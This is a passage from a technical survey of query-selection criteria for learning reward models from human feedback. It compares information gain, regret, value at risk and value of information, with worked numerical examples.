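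Part of the average gain came from the candidate pool. IDRL could draw queries from the behavior of both its candidate policies and the current policy, while the other methods could use only the current policy's. The extra queries usually helped, but on a swimming task IDRL did better without them. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the contents of the pool caused much of the variation between tasks.

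### Better policies from less accurate rewards

On the small maps, IDRL produced better policies than the other methods, even though its reward models usually had a larger average error across all states. IDRL had not asked about places that no candidate policy would visit.

A large reduction in reward error can also improve the policy only slightly. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) tested a query method called CRED with ten simulated users on a grid map and a street map. Compared with the best alternative, CRED reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% on the grid map and 97% on the street map, but its policies were only 5 and 1 percentage points more accurate. On the street map, accuracy was already 90% before the first query, which left little room for improvement.

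A team that scores selection methods by how well they predict held-out choices could therefore reject a method that gives better policies. But Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL aims at a good policy in a single environment and may not suit a reward model that has to generalize. If a team reuses the reward model for new prompts or a stronger policy, the errors IDRL left uncorrected may start to matter. Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing queries that lead to good policies over a range of environments.

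### Rewards that lead to the same behavior

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let developers decide which differences between reward functions matter. Developers supply a measure f(R, R′) of how closely two reward functions agree. The method then chooses the query after which two reward functions drawn from the posterior should agree as closely as possible. In symbols, it maximizes

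Σ E[P(q | R) · P(q | R′) · f(R, R′)] / E[P(q | R)],

where the sum covers the labeler's possible answers q, and the averages E are over reward functions drawn from the current posterior. One set of draws is enough to score every query in the pool, because the formula reweights them for each possible answer.

For example, suppose three reward functions are equally likely. R1 and R2 lead to the same behavior, and R3 leads to different behavior. Let f be 0 for the same behavior and −1 for different behavior, and suppose the labeler makes no mistakes. A query that separates R3 from the other two and a query that separates R1 from the other two each give 0.92 bits of information about the reward. The first query scores 0, the best possible, because the reward functions left after either answer all lead to the same behavior. The second scores −1/3 because one answer leaves both R2 and R3 possible,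 which lead to different behavior.

Expected information gain is a special case, in which a higher score means more certainty about the parameters themselves. Other choices of f treat two reward functions as alike if they predict the same answers to a set of queries or rank a set of trajectories similarly. Developers can take these queries and trajectories from the setting where they will use the reward model.

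Researchers define equivalence between reward functions in several ways. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes reward functions that rank all policies in the same order from those that share the same best policies but may rank the others differently.

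With the KL penalty used for language models, it is much rarer for two reward functions to have exactly the same optimal policy. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged when there is no penalty, but with one it has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient τ. Since the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/τ), two reward functions give the same policy only if their difference is the same for every response to a given prompt. A useful measure for language models therefore has to capture how close two reward functions are to equivalent, and give almost no weight to disagreements about responses neither policy would produce.

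Ellis and colleagues ran three experiments that tested the reward model in a different setting from the one where simulated labelers answered. In one, the labelers compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the reward model then judged comments from a philosophy forum. The reward was a weighted sum of scores such as readability, sentiment and relevance. Another experiment switched between artificial datasets, and the third between feeding robots. The new criterion beat expected information gain on every measure of agreement.

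Some of this advantage comes from giving the new criterion examples from the target setting, which expected information gain did not have. The experiments scored the learned rewards by the same measures of agreement that the method was designed to improve, and none of them trained a policy. The method needs samples from a posterior over the parameters, and Ellis and colleagues leave its extension to deep networks for future work.

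### Information about the reward against information about regret

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares the two goals directly. Its method learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. It picks a situation, and an expert who sometimes makes mistakes shows what to do. The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning its regret is below a limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

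Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG are two criteria for choosing demonstrations. Reward-EIG measures the expected information gain about the reward, while PAC-EIG measures the expected information gain about the policy's mistakes. In each state, PAC-EIG compares every alternative action with the policy's current choice and classifies it as no better, slightly better, or better by at least ε(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It then selects the demonstration expected to give the most information about these classifications. Once the learner knows that braking is better than accelerating at a red light, PAC-EIG stops selecting demonstrations of that situation, but Reward-EIG may still select them to find out how much better braking is.

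The sorting separates "no better" from "slightly better", so PAC-EIG assigns some value to resolving near-ties. In practice this value is small, because the expert chooses almost at random between two nearly equal actions, so a demonstration gives little information about which is better.

On a 10-by-10 map where the agent always started in one of two places, PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG. A version that weighted each mistake by how often the policy visits the state did much better, reaching zero regret within 50 demonstrations. On an 8-by-8 map where the agent could start anywhere, the reward and policy criteria did equally well, both at learning the reward and at lowering regret.

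The gain on the larger map thus came from weighting mistakes by the policy's visits. Separating mistakes from the rest of the reward was not enough. The weighting should help most when a policy uses a small part of what is possible, as a language model does, and least when everything the reward covers is relevant. But these maps had at most 100 states, and Bajgar and colleagues averaged results over only 16 random maps of each kind.

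They also prove that PAC-EIG reaches its goal in a limited number of demonstrations. If no policy meets the standard yet, some demonstration will give at least a minimum amount of information, and since the initial uncertainty is finite, the process has to end. The limit is far too loose for planning a budget. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, ε and δ of 0.1 and a fairly reliable expert (β = 4), it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

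### Replacing the candidate policies

The main obstacle to using IDRL with language models is the compute needed to train a policy for each sampled reward function and repeat this as answers come in.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this approach less demanding for robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It trains several reward models and, for each, a value function that estimates future reward. It then selects the pair of trajectories whose difference in value two of these functions disagree about most. If one function gives the trajectories values of 10 and 4 and another gives them 7 and 1, both put the difference at 6, so there is no disagreement for a human comparison to resolve. Taking the difference cancels any shift in value that the two trajectories share, as IDRL does with the cherry. Yang and colleagues report strong results on robot-arm tasks with as few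 as ten queries. The method still trains a value function for every reward model, but it needs no new interaction with the environment.

A forecast could be cheaper still. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict how a language model will change if developers replace its reward model, using only responses from the current policy. They sample 16 responses per prompt and score them with the old and new reward models. For any property f of a response, such as its length, they predict

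change in the average of f ≈ κ · Cov(f, r_new − r_old).

The covariance is calculated within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The constant κ reflects how far training goes. The formula follows from the optimal policy for the standard objective. Under that policy, a small change in reward shifts the average of f by the covariance between f and the change, divided by τ.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They made eight altered reward models that valued headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did, and trained policies from six starting points. They left two of the eight out of the main analysis because responses grew so long that many hit the length limit. For the other six, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its predictions agreed across starting points. It also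 explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length after 200 steps, and 66% with reward models trained on more data or from a different base model.

The saving is substantial. Each 200-step run took about 14 GPU-hours even for this small model, while a forecast needs only sampling and scoring.

The forecast from Wang and colleagues could be used in IDRL's second step, although they did not use it to choose queries. For two reward functions r₁ and r₂ drawn from the posterior, the forecast difference between the policies they would produce is κ · Cov(f, r₁ − r₂). Replacing f with the response features gives an estimate of d, which IDRL otherwise gets by training both policies. Developers would not need to know κ, because it scales the scores of all queries about the same two policies equally.

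The forecast is less reliable for over-optimization. Wang and colleagues also predicted how each altered reward model would affect the gap between the original reward model's score and a gold score. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the ranking had largely reversed. The ranking did not reverse for the replacement reward models trained on more data or from a different base model. The late errors were largest where the policy had moved farthest, and Wang and colleagues advise repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint.

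The earlier example with four responses shows how this can happen. D starts with a probability of 1% and a learned reward of 4, but its true reward is 0. A forecast from the reference policy, with κ set to 1/τ, puts D's probability at 4% for τ = 1 and 13% for τ = 0.25. The true probabilities are 13% and 99%. In the forecast, average quality also rises steadily as the penalty weakens, but actual average quality rises and then collapses. The forecast assumes the reward's effect stays the same as the policy changes, but D's influence grows as D becomes more common.

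The forecast also depends on which responses are sampled. Sixteen responses from the reference policy have only a 15% chance of including D, and without D the forecast cannot show that the policy will move toward it. Forecasts could therefore replace candidate policies for short stretches of training, with fresh samples at each checkpoint, but finding rare responses would still require a trained policy or a much larger search.

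## Regret, tail risk and value-of-information criteria

IDRL looks for the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, but that uncertainty only approximates how much reward a wrong choice would lose. Other criteria measure the loss directly. Maximum regret is the largest possible loss under any plausible reward function. Value at risk is the loss that a policy has a stated probability, such as 95%, of not exceeding. Value of information is how much an answer is expected to reduce the average loss.

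### Minimax regret in preference elicitation

Preference elicitation is the study of how software can find a good option for someone, such as a product or a plan, by asking a few questions about what they want. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied the case where the option is a policy. They assume that the true reward function lies in a known set, and they assign no probabilities within it. With J(π, r) for the return of policy π under reward function r, they define

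regret(π, r) = max J(π′, r) − J(π, r), over all policies π′,

maximum regret(π) = max regret(π, r), over all r in the set.

The minimax-regret policy has the smallest maximum regret over a set of reward functions. If that maximum is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ under any reward function in the set.

Maximizing the worst-case return is a more familiar kind of caution than minimizing the maximum regret, and the two can favor different policies. Suppose policy X returns 10 under one possible reward function and 4 under another, while policy Y returns 6 under both. Y has the better worst-case return. Minimax regret favors X, because X returns at most 2 less than the better policy under either reward function, while Y can return 4 less.

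Regan and Boutilier keep an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each action in each state. Each question asks whether one of these rewards is above the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval. To choose the question, they consider the minimax-regret policy and the policy that could beat it by the most. They multiply each interval's width by how often the action is taken in that state, using whichever policy takes it more often, and ask about the reward with the largest product. A wide interval scores zero if neither policy ever takes the action in that state.

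The method was tested on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, maximum regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, which proves that the policy is optimal. The reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width at the end. A rule that always halved the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources to two servers, 200 questions brought regret close to zero. On average, the questions covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

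The simulated users in these tests never made mistakes. With real people, one wrong answer could permanently remove the true reward function from the set. Exact calculation was also feasible only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that finding the minimax-regret policy is intractable in general.

### Maximum regret for comparison queries

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, turned regret into a criterion for comparisons and added probabilities. Their method samples possible reward weights and finds the best behavior for each sample. For two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, with best behaviors B₁ and B₂, the score is

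P(w₁) · P(w₂) · [regret of B₁ under w₂ + regret of B₂ under w₁],

where P is the posterior probability. The labeler compares the two behaviors with the highest score. Each is the best behavior under one plausible reward function and a bad one under the other. The criterion therefore protects against settling on a behavior that the user would strongly dislike.

For example, suppose w₁ rates response A 3 points above response B, and w₂ rates B 4 points above A. Acting on w₁ when w₂ is true loses 4 points, and the opposite mistake loses 3. If the posterior probabilities of w₁ and w₂ are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.3 × 0.2 × 7 = 0.42.

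Wilde and his coauthors compared this criterion with expected information gain, which they labeled "Entropy", in three simulated tasks with ten queries each. They measured path error, the extra cost of the learned behavior as a fraction of the lowest possible cost, computed with the simulated user's true weights.

In a driving task with four features, maximum regret and information gain ended about equal. Maximum regret learned faster at first, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. In a version with more features, maximum regret had a mean and median error close to zero after 8 queries, while information gain still had a median error of about 0.05 after 10. The gap was widest for a mobile robot with 19 weights, one for travel time and one for each of 18 areas the robot might have to use or avoid. Maximum regret converged in nearly all trials after 5 queries. After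 8 queries, information gain had a median error of zero but a mean error of about 0.15.

The robot task was easier than its 19 weights suggest. For each start and goal, the methods had only 5 to 32 routes to choose from, and the simulated users answered correctly 99% of the time. Five error-free answers can in principle single out one of 32 options, so an efficient method should converge after about 5 queries, as happened here. A language model has far more possible responses.

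Maximum regret also led to easier questions, because one of the two behaviors is usually much better than the other. The tests used only simulated users. In the four-feature driving task, they gave the correct answer with a mean probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under information gain. With more features the figures were 0.96 and 0.92, and in the robot task there was no difference.

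The advantage was smaller in a later simulation. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used a driving task with 10 features, in which maximum regret and information gain chose from the same 200 behaviors. After 20 choices between two behaviors, with an option to call them about equal, the learned behavior earned 97% of the best possible reward under either criterion and 94% under random selection. Maximum regret again produced behavior as good as information gain did, despite estimating the reward weights less accurately. The study's human participants answered only queries chosen at random or by information gain, not by maximum regret.

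The 2021 study measured regret as a difference in reward, while the 2020 one used a ratio. The difference is better for a reward model learned from comparisons, because adding the same amount to every reward changes the ratio but not the difference.

Low regret in one setting may not carry over to another. In the four-feature driving task, Wilde and colleagues found that a learned reward's path error in new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with its path error in the training scenario, but only 0.28 with the error in its weights. But for the mobile robot, neither error predicted performance on new routes, because learning about the areas along one route reveals little about the areas along another.

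### When an implausible reward sets the worst case

The usual objection to worst-case criteria is that a far-fetched reward function can determine the result. Regan and Boutilier's method treats every function in the set alike, however unlikely. Weighting by posterior probability helps once labelers' answers count against the far-fetched function. In the 2020 simulations, the method assumed that labelers answer correctly 85% of the time. One contradicting answer therefore reduces a reward function's weight to 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of the weight of a function that the answer supports. Three contradicting answers reduce it to about half a percent.

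Some reward functions are absurd only about responses that nobody has compared. A function that gives an enormous reward to strings of broken code can fit every human comparison as well as a sensible function does, so no comparison has lowered its weight. Its regret may also be large enough to produce the highest score. A team would then use its labels to compare broken code, unless it had given such functions a low probability from the start.

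The KL penalty offers some protection against overrated responses if developers include it when they calculate regret. Suppose the reference policy gives a nonsense response a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the penalty coefficient τ is 0.5. The optimal policy would produce that response often only if its reward exceeded the others by about 23 points, so overrating it by 10 points would add almost nothing to the regret. The penalty gives much less protection against overrated responses that the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples, but a policy is also more likely to exploit those errors.

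### Value at risk and when to stop asking

Value at risk comes from finance, where firms use it to describe possible market losses. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses it to decide where a robot needs help. A person then provides demonstrations or critiques, not comparisons. In a demonstration query, the person shows the right action in a situation the robot has chosen. In a critique query, the person watches the robot and marks parts of its behavior as good or bad.

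The method works as follows:

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior, and find the policy π that is best under the most probable one.
2. For each state s and each sampled reward function R, calculate the loss V*(s) − V^π(s). V* is the best return possible from that state under R, and V^π is the return that π would collect.
3. Sort the losses for each state. The value at risk at the 95% level is the loss that 95% of the samples do not exceed.
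4. Query the state with the highest value at risk, update the posterior with the answer and repeat. Stop when the highest value at risk is below a threshold ε.

With 100 samples, the 95% value at risk is the 95th smallest loss. Brown and colleagues add a margin to allow for the limited number of samples.

With the stopping rule, a team can stop when the policy is good enough instead of after a fixed number of queries. Dividing each loss by the best possible return turns ε into a percentage. With a threshold of 5%, the robot stops querying once there is at least a 95% probability, for each state taken separately, that its return is within 5% of the best possible. A reward model learned from comparisons has no natural zero for calculating a percentage, so a team would have to set the threshold as a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, a loss of 0.1 on a single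 response means labelers would prefer the best response to the chosen one 52.5% of the time.

Brown and colleagues tested demonstration queries on 8-by-8 maps with 48 features. The policy's loss fell faster when queries were chosen by value at risk than when they were chosen at random or at the state where the right action was most uncertain. A smaller map illustrates why. Every route from the cells on the right side passed through a blue cell, so learning the reward for blue could not change what the robot should do there. Choosing by uncertainty still put two queries beside blue cells. Choosing by value at risk put the first query beside a blue cell and the second beside a yellow cell, which the robot could avoid.

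For critique queries, Brown and colleagues compared value at risk with ARC, which chooses queries by information gain about the reward. ARC learned more from each query but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for value at risk. Value at risk had only a modest advantage over random selection on these maps, probably because nearly every state had informative features. On a map with a barrier, random selection needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations than value at risk to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. These additional tests were designed to show where value at risk has a larger advantage, so the figure isn't typical.

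They also simulated teaching a robot where to put a flower vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The method generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects and requested a demonstration for the one with the highest value at risk. A program that knew the true reward provided the demonstrations. Over 100 trials, these requests led to smaller placement errors than random ones. The value at risk stayed above the actual worst-case error and came closer to it with each demonstration, which is evidence that the stopping rule works when the model of the reward is right.

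The choice of level can change both the query and the decision to stop. Suppose a team has 100 sampled reward functions and two states to consider. In the first state, the policy loses 4 under 10 of the reward functions and nothing under the rest. In the second, it loses 100 under 4 of them and nothing under the rest. At the 95% level, the value at risk is 4 in the first state and 0 in the second, so the method would query the first. At the 97% level, the values are 4 and 100, so it would query the second. If only the second state were left, a team using the 95% level would stop, even though the average loss there is 4.

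Regan and Boutilier make a similar objection to an earlier percentile criterion, noting that it gives no bound on performance. One reply is that a team has to decide how much risk to accept anyway, and choosing a percentile level makes that decision explicit. Alternatively, the team can average the losses in the worst 5% of samples, which gives 80 for the second state. This still requires choosing a level, but the average includes any severe losses beyond it.

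In a language model, a prompt corresponds to a state. The team would use value at risk to identify prompts where the policy might be making a serious mistake, but would need another criterion to decide which two responses to compare.

### Value of information

Value of information is the expected improvement in the final decision from an answer. Let V(belief) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve, averaged over the reward functions in the posterior. For a query with possible answers a,

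value of information = Σ P(a) · V(belief after a) − V(belief).

Maximum regret and value at risk measure how much a policy could currently lose. Value of information also depends on what each answer would change. Maximizing it optimizes the average outcome, so it doesn't protect against any particular bad case.

Suppose response A has a known reward of 1, while B's reward is 3 with probability 40% and −2 with probability 60%. B is worth 0 on average, so A is the better choice. If a query revealed B's reward, the policy could choose B when it is worth 3 and A otherwise, for an average of 1.8. The query is therefore worth 0.8. If B's reward were either 3 or 1.5, with the same probabilities, the query would still give 0.97 bits of information, but its value would be zero because B is better than A in both cases.

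In the earlier example, the most that any amount of labeling could be worth for each choice is its expected loss, which is 0.004 for the poems and about 0.05 for the medical answers.

Value of information takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the best policy after every possible answer to every query. With a pool of 10,000 pairs and two possible answers each, choosing a single query means finding 20,000 policies. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) describes a shortcut for product recommendations, where software shows a user two products and the user keeps the better one. If users choose without error, the pair with the highest expected value to the user is also the comparison with the highest value of information.

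To see why, we can take any pair used as a query and replace each product with whatever the software would recommend if the user chose that product. Letting the user pick from the new pair is worth at least as much as asking the original question and then making a recommendation, so no query can be worth more than the best pair to offer.

Software can repeat this replacement until the pair stops changing. This doesn't always find the best pair, but it is fast. With 506 products, it took 0.05 seconds, compared with two weeks for an exact search by value of information. In most simulations, the software found the best product after a few queries. Viappiani and Boutilier prove the same result for a worst-case version, which scores a query by the minimax regret that would remain after the less helpful answer. When users make errors as in the Bradley–Terry model, the best pair to offer may not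 be the best query, but the possible shortfall is small in practice.

For a single prompt, the shortcut is to compare two responses, each the best choice under a different part of the posterior. The shortcut is harder to apply to a policy that answers many prompts, because labelers compare individual responses rather than whole policies.

The KL penalty makes the calculation easier. Under the standard objective, the best achievable value for a prompt x is

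τ · log Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̄(x, y)/τ),

where r̄ is the average reward over the posterior. A team could estimate this from sampled responses and their scores, without training a policy for every possible answer. As with the forecasts in the previous section, the estimate would miss any overrated response that the sample does not contain.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a value-of-information method called REVOIR to decide whether an AI assistant should ask a clarifying question or act on an ambiguous request. REVOIR estimates the reward after an answer, subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying, and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a version that used information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty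 was low enough were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests, and the questions were about what one user wanted from one request, a much smaller problem than learning a reward model.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, as most value-of-information methods do. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) objects that this can make useful queries appear worthless. Suppose A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of x + y − 1.6, where x and y are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning that x is 1 raises B's expected reward to only −0.1, so A remains the best choice and a query about x alone has no value. The same is true of y. But learning both is worth 0.1, because there is a 25% chance that both are 1, which gives B a reward of 0.4.

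Considering every possible sequence of queries would solve this, but there are far too many. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) gives an approximation for long series of medical tests and similar observations, based on the statistical properties of large samples. A KL penalty also makes the problem less severe. The optimal policy then shifts slightly whenever the expected rewards change, so an answer can have some value without changing which response is best.

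### When the true reward is not among the hypotheses

All three criteria miss an error that every hypothesis shares, just as disagreement misses an error that every ensemble member shares. In the earlier example with four responses, suppose every hypothesis gives D a reward of 4 instead of the true 0, so D is the best response under all of them. Without a KL penalty, all three scores are then zero, so none of the criteria would lead to another label being collected.

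Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what a team can guarantee when the true reward function is among the hypotheses but the feedback does not single it out. This is the problem of partial identifiability. They call the reward functions that fit all the feedback the feasible set. Most existing methods choose one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output x that minimizes

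max L(r, x), over all r in the feasible set,

where L is the loss from using x if r is the true reward function. If x is a policy and L is its regret, this is minimax regret. The value at the minimum is the smallest loss that anyone can guarantee with the available feedback. If it is too large, the team has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

They illustrate this by estimating how much better one driving policy is than another, given six pieces of feedback. Among the feasible reward functions, the difference in return ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, is the safest estimate because it can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy was better.

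The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set. In this method, each comparison excludes every reward function that disagrees with it, so one labeling mistake can exclude the true one. The true reward function is also missing from the set if the model's features leave out something people care about.

A weaker guarantee holds if the hypotheses are only slightly wrong. If some reward function in the set gives the difference in return between any two policies to within η of the truth, a policy with a maximum regret of δ loses at most δ + η. In the example with D, δ is 0 and η is 4, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 4. As with errors that an ensemble shares, estimating η takes outside evidence. A team could ask people to examine a random sample of the policy's current responses. If they find no serious error in 59 responses, the team can be 95% confident that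 such errors affect fewer than 5% of the policy's responses.

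## One worked example under every criterion

A small example makes it easier to compare the criteria. Suppose a team can ask labelers about three yes-or-no facts:

- **Bulleted layout.** The reward model scores bullet points above plain paragraphs. There is a 50% chance that people prefer the opposite, and a policy that acts on the wrong guess loses 0.05 in reward.
- **Confident answers with references.** The reward model scores these above cautious answers without references. There is a 10% chance that this is wrong because the references are invented, and the loss is then 1.
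- **Archaic spelling.** The reward model's guess about whether people like it has a 50% chance of being wrong. No plausible policy uses archaic spelling, so the loss is 0.

The three facts are independent, and their losses add up.

The second error is realistic. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from language models that search the web. In a sample of those conversations, irrelevant citations correlated with users' preferences almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (Bradley–Terry coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). A reward model trained on such votes could learn to favor citations regardless of their content.

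### If every answer is correct

The table shows each criterion's score for a query about each fact.

| Criterion | Layout | References | Archaic spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the reward, in bits | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Variance of the return difference | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 95% level | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 85% level | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
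| Value of information | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0 |

Information gain depends only on how uncertain the team is about a fact, so the references come last. The value of information is the expected loss that a correct answer removes, which is the probability of a wrong guess times its loss. With two queries, a team ranking by information gain would ask about layout and archaic spelling, reducing its expected loss from 0.125 to 0.1. A team ranking by value of information would ask about the references and then the layout, reducing its expected loss to zero.

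For the variance, we compare a policy that acts on the reward model's guess with one that does the opposite. If q is the probability that the guess is wrong and L is the loss, the two policies' returns differ by L in one direction or the other, and the variance of that difference is 4q(1 − q)L². The method of Lindner and colleagues could compare two policies that differ in both layout and references. The variance would then be 0.3625, nearly all of it from the references.

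Maximum regret is the loss from a wrong guess. Wilde and colleagues also multiply this loss by the posterior probabilities, which gives 0.025 for layout and 0.18 for the references, so the choice is the same.

The references have a 90% chance of causing no loss, so their value at risk is 1 at the 95% level but 0 at the 85% level. At the 85% level, the team would ask about layout instead.

The criteria also differ in how unlikely a serious error must be before they rank layout first. As the probability that the reward model is wrong about the references falls below 10%, value at risk at the 95% level switches to layout at 5%, and value of information switches below 2.5%. The posterior-weighted version of maximum regret switches at about 1.3%. The variance criterion doesn't switch until about 0.06%, because it squares the loss. Unweighted maximum regret never switches as long as the error is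 possible.

### If labelers make mistakes

Suppose a labeler answers correctly with probability a. An answer that contradicts the reward model's guess is right with probability qa overall, and mistaken with probability (1 − q)(1 − a). If the team changes its decision whenever it gets such an answer, it gains L in the first case and loses L in the second. The value of one answer is therefore

L · (a − (1 − q)),

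or zero if this is negative, because the team would then ignore the answer. A single answer has value only if the labeler is more reliable than the current guess.

For layout, an answer with 90% accuracy is worth 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.02. For the references, the current guess is 90% likely to be right. If labelers judge references correctly only 70% of the time, one contradicting answer raises the probability that the guess is wrong from 10% to 21%. That is too low to change the decision, so a single answer is worth nothing.

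Two contradicting answers raise the probability that the guess is wrong to 38%, and three raise it to 59%, which is enough to change the guess. With three answers, there is a 3.43% chance that the guess is wrong and all three labelers say so, and a 2.43% chance that the guess is right and all three are mistaken. The three answers are therefore worth 0.0343 − 0.0243 = 0.01.

A team that looks only one answer ahead would never get that far. It would ask about layout once and then stop, because a second layout answer would also be worth zero. Its expected loss would then be 0.105, nearly all of it from the references.

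*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes this problem for experiments that either succeed or fail, and compares it to judging a baseball player after one turn at bat. The value of repeated experiments follows an S-curve, staying near zero at first, then rising, then levelling off. The recommended solution is to calculate the value of k answers together for each k, divide by k, and use the highest average as the score. For the references, the best choice is k = 8, which gives a total value of 0.045, or 0.0056 per answer. The team would still ask about layout first, then about the references.

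The same work suggests a quick test for an S-curve, checking whether two answers are worth more than one. That test fails here because one answer and two answers are both worth zero. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the value of information has diminishing returns from the start under a natural measure of its amount. But a labeling team has to buy whole answers, so it can still face the S-curve.

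More accurate answers can avoid the problem. If a labeler with tools for checking references is right 95% of the time, one answer is worth 0.05, more than eight unaided answers together. A modest improvement might not be enough. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI model had supposedly extracted from news articles. People who could read the full article were right 86% of the time. At that accuracy, one answer about the references would still be worth zero, but two together would be worth 0.056.

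Accounting for labeler noise doesn't correct the ranking by information gain. A layout answer at 90% accuracy gives 0.53 bits, while an answer about the references gives 0.30 bits from a labeler with tools and 0.04 bits from one without. The layout answer scores highest even though the answer about the references from a labeler with tools is worth 2.5 times as much. The variance criterion handles this case better because one answer about the references, even without tools, lowers the variance of the return difference by 0.023, compared with 0.0016 for a layout answer. The team would therefore keep asking about the references until the evidence was strong enough to matter.

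These calculations assume that labelers make mistakes independently. If labelers like references whether real or fake, they will give the same answer in both cases, and collecting more answers will not help. Access to the sources may reduce this bias. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions and preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that people preferred answers with fewer citations, other things being equal. They note that the annotators had access to the cited sources, but the annotators were also researchers, so their expertise may explain the difference.

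### Why information gain can rank queries badly

In the example, information gain ranks layout above the references, although the layout answer has a quarter of the value. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that for any ρ above zero, however small, there is a decision problem with two queries that require equal resources, in which the query with the higher information gain has less than ρ times the value of the other.

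The proof uses two facts like these. The guess about the first is wrong with probability ½, at a loss of ε. The guess about the second is wrong with a probability q below ½, at a loss of 1. A correct answer gives 1 bit about the first fact and less than 1 bit about the second, whatever ε is. The values of the two answers are ε/2 and q, so their ratio is

ε / (2q).

With ε = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the ratio is 0.25. If the loss from a wrong layout fell to 0.0005, the ratio would fall to 0.0025, but the information gains would not change. Tuisov divides both losses by 1 + ε to keep the total at or below 1, which does not change the ratio.

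Measuring only information about the best policy doesn't solve this, as the earlier example of the poems and medical answers showed. This measure rules out archaic spelling, but layout still gives 1 bit and the references give 0.47. However, Tuisov's result is about the worst case and doesn't establish how often information gain ranks real queries badly.

Low information does limit value. Tuisov also proves that an answer is worth at most

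L · √(I/2),

where L is now the largest possible loss and I is the information gain in nats. For layout, this limit is 0.029. Since an answer about the references is worth 0.1, a team could rule out layout as the first query without calculating its exact value. This could save work in a large candidate pool, because information gain is often easier to compute.

The team can fix this by including the loss from a wrong guess in its measure. Information gain is exactly the value of information for a task where the team states a probability for each possible truth and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. In that task, archaic spelling matters as much as layout. A simple correction is to multiply each fact's information gain by the loss from guessing it wrong. With perfect answers, the scores become 0.05 for layout, 0.47 for the references and 0 for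 archaic spelling.

A more general approach defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve given current beliefs. The expected drop in this uncertainty is exactly the value of information. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (2022) uses this definition to choose measurements of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. For many common losses, including weighted squared error, *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) derives a formula that avoids searching for the best decision after every possible answer.

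A criterion that accounts for the loss can still use far more queries than necessary if it looks only one answer ahead. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) constructs problems with n hypotheses where both information gain and one-step value of information need on the order of n/log n times as many queries as the best strategy.

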